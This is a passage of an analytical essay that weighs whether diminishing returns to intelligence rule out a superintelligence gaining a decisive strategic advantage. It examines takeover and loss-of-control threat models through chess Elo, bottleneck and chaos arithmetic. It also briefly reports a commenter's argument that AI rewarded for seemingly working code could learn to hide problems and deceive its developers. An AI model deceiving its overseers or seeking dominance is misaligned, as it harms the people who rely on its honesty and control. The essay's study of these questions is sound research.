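# Diminishing returns to intelligence as an argument against decisive superintelligence

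## Diminishing returns, decisive advantage, and how the argument joins them

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that each further gain in cognitive ability achieves less in the real world than the one before. They conclude that even an AI far smarter than any human could not overpower everyone else through intelligence alone. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the philosopher Magnus Vinding have argued along these lines, as have the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They are responding to a scenario in which one machine, or the group that controls it, pulls so far ahead that nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had warned of it before that.

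In this argument, intelligence means the ability to take in information and reason from it to good decisions. Barak and Edelman use nearly the same definition. Some writers use the word more broadly to mean the ability to achieve goals, but then a more intelligent agent gets more of what it wants almost by definition, which leaves little to argue about. Payoff is what an agent gets from its intelligence, such as discoveries, income, won contests or power. Returns diminish when each equal addition to an input adds less to the output than the one before, though the output may keep rising.

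A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans in practically every cognitive field. It might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Katja Grace (2014), summarizing Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 7*, writes that a project gains this advantage when it is far enough ahead of other projects in capability, so the advantage is relative. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds a close analogue in the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* and thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

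### The argument in four steps

Nobody in this debate states the argument in quite this form, but the pieces fit together as follows.

1. Above human level, each gain in intelligence adds less payoff than the gain before.
2. What a superintelligence could still gain by thinking better is therefore small beside what other resources bring, such as money, factories, armies and allies.
3. Its rivals are humans equipped with AI, not unaided humans.
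4. So no system wins decisively by being smarter.

Kelly relies mostly on step 1, arguing that solving problems takes experiments and time as well as thought. Vinding relies on step 2 and treats cognitive ability as one resource among many. Barak and Edelman accept step 1 for long-range planning in particular and rely heavily on step 3.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a precise model of step 1. An agent chooses from a pool of hypotheses, a fraction r of which would be productive if tested. The agent's intelligence is the probability β that it picks the best hypothesis; otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore β + (1 − β)r, and a smarter agent's advantage over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances.

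If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.1 chooses a productive one 19 per cent of the time and an agent with β = 0.9 chooses one 91 per cent of the time, so the second agent advances 4.8 times as fast. This ratio rises as productive hypotheses get rarer, but it never exceeds nine (0.9/0.1). Raising β from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 added only 2 to 12 per cent in Luuk's simulations.

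Some of that flattening comes from the set-up, in which nobody can do better than choose perfectly from a fixed list. A real superintelligence might think of hypotheses that its rivals never list. A ninefold speed-up is also not obviously small, and whether it is small enough for step 2 depends on who has it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A ninefold gain would fall far short of that, even if it carried over to everything the team did. But if a state that already commands a tenth of the world's resources had the same gain, it would draw level with everyone else combined.

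In the same discussion, a commenter, diegocaleiro, objected to Christiano's estimate on the grounds that a project need not outproduce the world. It might be enough to overpower some well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that stealing works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world, and that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its own assets confiscated. Their disagreement is about step 2, how far intelligence can be converted into the other resources, which a formula for choosing hypotheses cannot settle.

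### The growth curve and the payoff curve

People use "diminishing returns to intelligence" for two different relationships. The growth curve relates the computing power, research and money put into an AI to the intelligence that results. The payoff curve relates intelligence to what its owner gains from it. The four steps concern the payoff curve, while much of the literature concerns the growth curve, and the two are easy to confuse.

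*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the analogy of a nuclear pile to lay out three positions on the growth curve. How the reaction develops depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out.

The matching case for AI is the "fizzle". Most interesting computing tasks require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that invests work w in improving itself gets back only log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence starts at 6.908, rises to 6.915, and then barely changes.

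In the "combustion" case, k is just above one. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades because smart agents reinvest what they discover, and AI speeds this up gradually, with no single system contributing more than a small part of the total. In the "explosion" case, k is well above one. The argument for this case is that human evolution produced substantial gains in cognition without exponentially more selection, and that an AI could use the gains from science to make its brain bigger or faster, which humans have never been able to do. Yudkowsky expects large returns.

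The fizzle case also shows how the two curves can be confused. In Yudkowsky's scenario for it, engineers build machines equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, partly because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. This is a claim about the payoff from intelligence, not about how hard such machines are to build.

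Ed Felten, a computer scientist, argued for something close to the fizzle in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm and reaches roughly T log(T) by time T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000 it grows 2.2-fold, while a straight line through the origin would double. Felten found it very plausible that machine design behaves this way but did not claim to know.

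Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic review finding that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry used more labour and capital. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about decisive advantage, citing Brundage and Werner on diminishing returns to scaling up computing power and data as a reason to expect smaller leads.

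All of this bears on how smart machines will get, and how soon. But the speed and expense of improving a machine don't determine how much it gains from the improvement, or whether it could then beat everyone. Barak and Edelman grant that there will be a system far better than today's humans across many fields, which leaves the payoff curve to examine.

### Why a small gain can still decide a contest

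Suppose step 1 is entirely correct. Step 4 still does not follow from it, and chess is enough to show why.

Chess players and programs carry an Elo rating, which rises and falls with their results. A player who leads an opponent by d points has an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Let two programs differ only in computing power, and assume that each doubling adds 60 points.

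| Doublings | Computing power, relative to the rival | Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 60 | 59% |
| 2 | 4 times | 120 | 67% |
| 5 | 32 times | 300 | 85% |
| 9 | 512 times | 540 | 96% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 600 | 97% |

Returns diminish here in two ways. The tenth doubling takes 512 times as much extra computing power as the first but adds the same 60 rating points. Later points also raise the expected score by less. The first 60 raise it by more than eight percentage points, and the last 60 by just over one. Even so, after ten doublings the stronger program has an expected score of 97 per cent.

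Sixty points per doubling is a cautious assumption, since the measured rates are higher. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that chess programs from 1957 to 2019 gained 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. Programs for the board game Go gained 246 per tenfold increase. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts the ratings of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, using a constant equivalent to 99 points per doubling. At these two chess rates, ten doublings would bring expected scores of 98.5 and 99.7 per cent respectively. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, while the best engines are rated above 3600. Taken at face value, that gap gives the highest-rated human an expected score of less than 2 per cent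 against those engines.

Here a small absolute gain has gone together with a large relative lead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, where a player of strength a takes a share a/(a + b) of the score against a player of strength b. If the rating rises by equal steps with each doubling of computing power, strength must grow as computing power raised to a fixed exponent. At 60 points per doubling, that exponent is almost exactly one half, so strength grows as the square root of computing power, which is a clear case of diminishing returns. Yet 1,024 times the computing power still gives about 32 times the strength, and hence odds of about 32 to 1, whether the two programs are primitive or superb, as long as the square-root relation holds.

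The choice of measure can therefore make a leader look barely ahead or far ahead. If one system is wrong once in a hundred tries and another once in a thousand, their accuracy differs by 0.9 percentage points, but the first makes ten times as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper bound, a developer whose computing power grows more slowly eventually catches up with one whose computing power grows faster, even though the difference in computing power grows exponentially. On many unbounded measures, the performance gap never closes. They also discuss positional rewards, which depend only on rank. For example, if a government contract goes to whichever model performs best, a tiny lead is enough to win the whole contract.

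### What could rescue the conclusion

The chess example shows that step 4 does not follow from step 1. Step 4 could still be true, because real contests may differ from the chess example in ways that favour the argument.

The returns to intelligence may have a ceiling. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a 2026 post on a computer chess forum, Uri Blass says that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 Elo points but now adds almost none for the top engines. Blass suspects that the effect would be larger if chess had no draws. A smarter engine cannot beat an opponent that already plays well enough to hold the draw.

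The weaker side may also get its own engine, which is step 3. Only the difference in ratings enters the formula, so if both players receive ten doublings, the expected score goes back to 50 per cent. Everything then depends on how far the leading system is ahead of the ones its rivals can use. *Against racing to AGI* mentions that competitors who can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) may always be able to catch up, which might keep the lead small.

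Luck also reduces the advantage that skill gives. In *Skat and Poker* (2020), economists at Heidelberg University analysed more than four million online games to see how widely players' ratings spread, since a game of pure chance would leave everybody with about the same rating. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in poker or the German card game skat. By the Elo formula, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent can expect 73 per cent of the score in chess and at most 54 per cent in poker. Similarly, if a coin toss settled nine out of ten games between the two programs with the 600-point gap, the stronger program's expected score would drop from 97 per cent to about 55, with no change in its skill.

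Luck protects a weaker player less when a game has many rounds. The Heidelberg economists found that skill prevails in poker over about a hundred games, so a slight edge could add up for a system that competes in markets every day. It would have less chance to add up in a war, which may have only one round.

How large an advantage must be to be decisive also depends on the contest. Pimpale notes that nuclear deterrence works as long as the victim of a first strike can still hit back, so an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to remove that ability completely. An expected score of 97 per cent would be overwhelming at chess, but a strike with a 97 per cent chance of disabling each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, would be a reckless gamble because the chance of disabling all of them would be under 5 per cent.

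So the value of a lead in intelligence depends on the contest, and the next question is which of these games real contests for power resemble.

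## Bottlenecks: why thinking alone may not be enough

A chess player can act on a better plan as soon as they find it, because both players know the rules and moving a piece requires no resources. A group seeking power over the rest of the world would need weapons, factories or medicines as well as plans, and these take experiments, materials and time. If those other inputs limit progress, extra intelligence soon stops helping much. This is the main reason to believe step 1 of the argument, and Kevin Kelly has been making the case since 2008.

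### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kelly coined the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He used it for the belief that only a lack of intelligence keeps problems from being solved. The essay responds to a scenario described by people who expected a "Singularity", a burst of technological progress driven by self-improving AI. In that scenario, an AI smarter than humans takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

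Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

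Kelly returned to the subject in 2017 with *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which makes five claims:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so it means nothing to call a machine smarter than humans.
2. The human mind is specialised rather than general-purpose, and artificial minds will be too.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
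5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The first two claims would make superintelligence impossible to define or to build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale, and expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others. But a mind with uneven abilities can still win, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Whether or not humans are "absolutely smarter" than octopuses, only humans have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky also answers the fourth claim by pointing out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one.

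The fifth claim bears most directly on the payoff from intelligence. Here Kelly repeats the argument about cells and colliders and answers the objection that an AI could run its experiments in simulation. Kelly writes that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that researchers still have to test it against the real thing at normal speed. Kelly also applies the argument to AI itself, since inventing a smarter mind takes data and trial and error as well as thought.

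Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and denies only that the results would be instant. That is too weak to support the assurance in *Thinkism* that readers can relax, because an AI that needed ten years of experiments to become unbeatable would still become unbeatable. In the later essay, Kelly is more cautious and concedes that the claims could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of Singularity is above zero.

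### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a project spends 60 per cent of its time on thinking and 40 per cent on experiments. Thinking then becomes k times faster, while the experiments take a fraction m of their former time. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.6/k + 0.4m).

Computer scientists call the basic version, in which m stays at 1, Amdahl's law.

| Thinking speed | Experiment time still needed | Speed-up of the project |
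|---|---|---|
| 10 times | all of it | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | all of it | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 times | all of it | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | half | 4.9 times |
| 100 times | a tenth | 22 times |
| 100 times | a hundredth | 100 times |

If experiments take as long as before, even infinitely fast thinking cannot make the project more than 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up thinking a million times instead of 100 times gains almost nothing. This is Kelly's argument in numbers, and the arithmetic is correct. But if better thinking also halves the time experiments take, the speed-up nearly doubles, and further cuts raise it steeply. The disagreement is therefore about m, or how far intelligence can reduce its own bottlenecks.

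Even a speedup capped at 2.5 times could matter in a contest. A weapons programme running that much faster than its rival's would do ten years' work in four and finish six years ahead. By comparison, the American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. The programme would not gain this lead if its rival had the same AI.

### Can intelligence shrink its own bottlenecks?

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly's first essay, lists four ways to get results sooner: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. It cites a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical tests simultaneously as an example of running many at once. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might choose experiments so well that it learns from ten what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out. That would be a 100-fold speed-up,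 as in the last row of the table.

*Think Twice* gives no case of anyone achieving such a saving, but it does give examples of knowledge that people had the means to acquire and didn't. Ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. In these cases the shortage seems to have been of ideas. One reader offered the Large Hadron Collider as the best current example of a real bottleneck, because particle accelerators have not improved nearly as steadily or rapidly as computer chips. The balloon and lens examples were chosen with hindsight, however, and nobody can tell how many of today's problems are short of ideas, like the balloon, and how many face a real bottleneck, like the collider.

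Running tests in parallel also has a limit. A batch of 1,536 tests takes as long as its slowest test, and a test that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. Kelly can fairly reply that ageing research needs many successive generations of experiments. Thinking faster only makes the wait feel longer. *Think Twice* describes a hypothetical mind running ten million times faster than a human one, for which about two hours would feel as long as all the time since the founding of Rome. A one-day experiment would feel to that mind like a wait of 27,000 years.

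Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Even if returns to quality diminish, a million fast copies of a good scientist could still achieve a great deal.

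The bottleneck formula weakens this reply. Speed and numbers mostly raise k, and raising k soon stops helping. Lowering m takes either better judgement about which experiments to run, which is a matter of quality, or the money and equipment to run more of them at once. So if quality has diminishing returns, the two remaining forms, speed and numbers, are the most exposed to Kelly's objection.

Yudkowsky's own evidence on whether adding more minds helps is mixed. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human brains combine badly because speech is slow. Copies of an AI might combine much better, since they could exchange information directly and, as *Think Twice* points out, pass a skill that one copy learns to all the rest.

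Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. If the rest of the work took as long as before, a 50-fold speedup would require that thinking now takes up about 98 per cent of the researchers' time. Yudkowsky has an easier route in mind, in which the researchers switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. Kelly doubts this kind of substitution, which is more plausible in software research than in cell biology.

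Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists several limits on intelligence: the slowness of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He argues that these limits are severe at first, and that intelligence can gradually get around most of them but never the laws of physics. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

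If a project is 60% thinking and 40% experiments, and thinking becomes 100 times faster, a tenfold overall speed-up would require experiment time to fall to less than a quarter of its original length. Amodei gives a reason to think this possible. Clinical trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work, and weak effects are hard to detect. By the usual statistical rule, a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show it. Designing more effective drugs would therefore shorten testing too, although a trial meant to find side effects after five years would still take five years.

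### Vinding on tools and the economy

Magnus Vinding extends the point from laboratories to the whole economy. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), he argues that a vast collection of people and tools already builds each new generation of technology, and that human ingenuity is only one part of it. The software engineer Ramez Naam gives the example of Intel, whose teams design new chips on computers that use the company's existing chips. Naam found that Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, despite this feedback loop.

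Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would have to improve the rest of the economy to get more. On this view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that the world's growth rate has jumped in the past, but sees recent trends in growth and hardware as reasons for doubt.

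This conclusion follows partly from Vinding's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. For an economy, that ability is close to its output. If intelligence means only taking in information and reasoning well, it is distinct from economic output, and it remains open whether a much better reasoner could find hardware and energy faster than people do.

Yudkowsky replies that economies keep growing because smart agents deliberately work around shortages, which is why the world did not run out of wheat in 1200. Vinding can answer that a whole civilisation did this over centuries, so it is hardly evidence about a single machine. Yudkowsky also suggests that an AI able to design proteins to order could build its own machinery and stop depending on most of what humans produce. But the AI would need other people's laboratories until that machinery worked, and the dispute is over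 how long that would take.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls it a false analogy to compare the gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, as people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelming often do. Humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, and chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences, and a step of that kind can happen only once. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, for instance, but they can't develop it for the first time again. Language and cumulative technology also developed mostly between early and modern humans, through culture, in people whose potential to learn was probably much like ours.

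Yudkowsky offers a good test of this. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 already had language and accumulating technology, so an enormous gap can open up after both of Vinding's thresholds have been crossed. But brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, so the gap came from five centuries of shared work, which is Vinding's point about culture. The example doesn't show either side how much of those five centuries a better mind could have skipped.

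Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that bigger brains brought increasing returns. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so larger brains spread only if their benefits outweighed the extra energy they needed. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and Yudkowsky infers that each addition was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. But the benefit here is surviving offspring, and our ancestors were also acquiring tools and language, so the gain is hard to attribute to brains alone. This history also provides little evidence about returns above the human level, where step 1 applies.

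Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wider than people think. A beginner is rated around 300, almost 2,600 points below the best human, and computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate only about 3600, some 700 points above the best human. But a lead of that size, which today's best engines already have, is enough to beat humans almost every time. Practice also accounts for much of the distance between a beginner and a champion, so the wide range in skill need not reflect an equally wide range in intelligence.

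### Chollet's argument from very intelligent people

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building AI systems, drew on evidence from humans in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that if the brain mainly determined success, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Because they don't, he reasoned that exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional power, and he concluded that our environment holds us back more than our brains do.

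The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Their work shows that rare minds can make outsized discoveries, but none of them became a ruler. In a 2017 post, *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding agrees that differences in IQ matter and that von Neumann was a mathematical genius of the highest rank. But von Neumann reportedly favoured bombing the Soviet Union without delay, and Vinding doubts that putting him in charge would have led to world domination. Gaining power takes other abilities, some of which aren't cognitive.

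Yudkowsky's main objection is that humans are too alike to reveal what a different kind of mind could do. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour such an ability, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average, or 10,000 times faster. Human limits have already proved a poor guide in at least one field. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about it.

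This defeats Chollet's argument as a proof that a superintelligence could not gain great power, but it is weaker evidence that one could. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, and each game was a complete and exact experiment that ran at computer speed. Cell biology and politics don't allow experiments like these.

### Mathematics, biology and business

Mathematics comes close to Go in this respect. As early as July 2024, DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The task consisted almost entirely of thinking, and AlphaProof did not have to wait for laboratory experiments.

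In 2017 Kelly suggested that humans might already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. Kelly has since said that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, "worked much better than anyone predicted", according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (2026). The bottleneck argument is separate from the 2017 suggestion, and the version of *Thinkism* on Kelly's site, last edited in November 2025, still includes it. An AI's proof of a theorem cannot refute the bottleneck argument, because proving a theorem doesn't require cells, colliders or factories, or give anyone control of them.

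Laboratory biology is closer to what Kelly had in mind. Suppose an AI designs new proteins, and one design in ten binds to its target. Only laboratory tests can show which designs bind, so the AI's thinking does not replace the experiment.

Greater intelligence can still make the experiment smaller by improving the designs. If each design has an independent 10 per cent chance of binding to its target, the laboratory needs to test 29 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 1 per cent, it would need to test 299. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and the slow trials in animals and people come later.

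Company profits would be hard to interpret as a test of Vinding's argument about the economy. They could stay flat because habits, regulations and old equipment stop firms from gaining much from a capable AI, as in the first stage of Amodei's account. They could also stay flat if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same AI, because competition may then force firms to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

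## Unpredictability: Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

A group with all the laboratories, money and factories it wanted would still have to decide how to use them, and a plan for gaining lasting power takes years to play out. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps least with such long-range decisions, because nobody can predict their results well. They expect AI to overtake humans in software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery, and people to use it for war and manipulation. But they doubt the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with aims of their own defeat humanity and destroy much or all of it.

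### Short-term and long-term AI

Short-term AI does work that people can judge on its own soon afterwards, such as winning a chess game, designing a bridge or choosing shares to hold for a week. Long-term AI pursues its own plans over years, for example to raise a company's value over a decade. Designing a bridge counts as short-term work, even though the bridge has to stand for much longer than a decade, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, which nobody can do with a national strategy.

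One reader objected that scientists also plan far ahead. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, and it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many jobs mix both kinds of work. Still, mathematicians can check a finished proof, whereas people may disagree about a business strategy long after it ends. Barak and Edelman mention Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, as a leader whose success is hard to judge even with hindsight.

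Barak and Edelman contrast two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and may recommend one for reasons people can follow. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Humans then decide. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that has no short explanation. Similarly, the only justification for giving up a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies, and the sacrifice works only if the player carries the plan through. A company with an AI chief executive would have to follow its strategy blindly for years. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

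### Humans with AI as the rival

Barak and Edelman argue that AI can take control only if two hypotheses are true:

1. A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

In step 3, Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a successful long-term AI, but they reject the idea that only such systems will be powerful. An AI able to defeat today's humanity might still lose to a later humanity equipped with short-term AI.

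Katja Grace makes the same comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), published by the research group AI Impacts. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but it might be hardly any faster than an artist of late 2022 who could use an image generator.

Barak and Edelman make six claims against the second hypothesis. Claim 1 is that information processing brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. This claim matters most for the payoff from intelligence, while the others are mainly about how engineers build AI. Claim 2 is that engineers may be able to extract equally powerful short-term modules from a long-term system. Claim 3 is that data and computing power may limit performance, so an AI could not improve endlessly by rewriting its own code. Claim 4 concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.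 If one step in a hundred leads to a dead end, a run of 100 steps reaches its reward 37 per cent of the time, but a run of 1,000 steps does so only about once in 23,000 tries. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, which is Claim 5. Claim 6 is that such training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is connected to the short-term objective.

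On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one commenter doubted that short-term training would keep these helpers on the human side. Developers who reward an AI for code that appears to work also reward it for hiding signs of trouble. If they later discover the deception and train against it, the AI may learn to plan further ahead to avoid discovery. The commenter's wild guess was a 40 per cent chance of a serious problem of this kind. Edelman replied that a company would bear many of the costs of such an AI, as it does with a dishonest employee, so it would have a reason to act.

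Another commenter pointed out that almost everyone might adopt long-term AI even if it were only slightly better, with an advantage equivalent to 50 per cent more computing power. It would then not need to defeat humans who relied on short-term AI, because few people would still do so.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error e₀ doubles every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts

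d × log₂(E/e₀) days.

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast fails once its error has grown 32-fold. Since 32 is five doublings, the forecast lasts ten days. A more precise forecaster gains the following:

| Initial error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| as before | 10 days |
| half | 12 days |
| 1/32 | 20 days |
| 1/1,000 | about 30 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 50 days |

Each halving of the error adds the same two days, so the horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. To forecast a year ahead in this example, a forecaster would have to cut the initial error by a factor of about 10⁵³, which no instrument could achieve. Real weather simulations stop being useful after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place do better. Within that limit, a small gain can still matter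 a lot, since two more days' warning of a hurricane may be enough to evacuate a city.

Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to behave similarly, although they don't claim that these are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises working on questions that are too hard for simple rules but not impossible to answer. They also cite Swedish test scores, which are lower on average for company heads and politicians than for doctors.

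AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence but doesn't necessarily reduce the skill needed to do as well as possible, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use. On this view, Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and AI than one might think, but not a gap close to zero.

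Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the use of chaos theory. Weather varies within a fixed range, she argued, so its present state eventually becomes useless for forecasting. Wealth and technology are far from their upper limits and have kept growing for a long time, which leaves room for long-term planning. Barak replied that this growth is the predictable part, which a simple rule describes well, and that the rest is just noise in the long run.

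Barak's answer is convincing about forecasting the whole economy, but less so about gaining a larger share of it. An investor who earns 7 per cent a year will, after 30 years, be 76 per cent richer than one who starts with the same sum and earns 5 per cent, even if neither ever looks more than a year ahead. A modest advantage in short-term decisions can therefore become a large long-term one if rivals don't copy it.

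### Steering instead of predicting

An agent may not need to predict far ahead if it can correct its course along the way. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses pinball to argue that chaos limits skill. According to a reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 240 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to roughly the width of the ball.

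Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that scores well and sends it back, and avoid the chaotic parts of the table, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces. One reviewer of the pinball post quotes a claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. A commenter on the post argues more generally that fast control can make up for poor prediction. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but control systems keep it in place through speed rather than intelligence.

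The forecast example shows how much speed helps. If errors double every two days, they grow by only 1.5 per cent between hourly corrections, but elevenfold between weekly ones. Correction also makes long plans more likely to succeed. A plan with 20 steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If the planner notices each failure and can retry that step once, the figure rises to 82 per cent.

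But steering requires the power to intervene. A pinball player has flippers, while someone steering a national economy needs money, authority or allies, which according to step 2 matter more than intelligence. Some failures also cannot be corrected afterwards. Barak and Edelman could add that frequent correction breaks a long plan into short tasks with measurable results, tasks that humans with short-term AI could do as well.

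That last answer is weakest when there is no time to consult a human. Grace expects AI agents to have a substantial advantage over humans with tools in rapidly changing strategic situations, but perhaps little in large, one-off tasks such as advanced science. Similarly, fetching a calculator is a nuisance for someone comparing prices in a shop, but it hardly delays a major financial decision.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if plans fail because the world is chaotic, human plans should fail too, yet people achieve a great deal. The argument from chaos therefore needs the further premise that humans have already found most of the patterns that make planning possible, and nobody has shown that they have. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the related point that a capable AI asked for a plan would choose one that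 did not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

### Bostrom's superpowers

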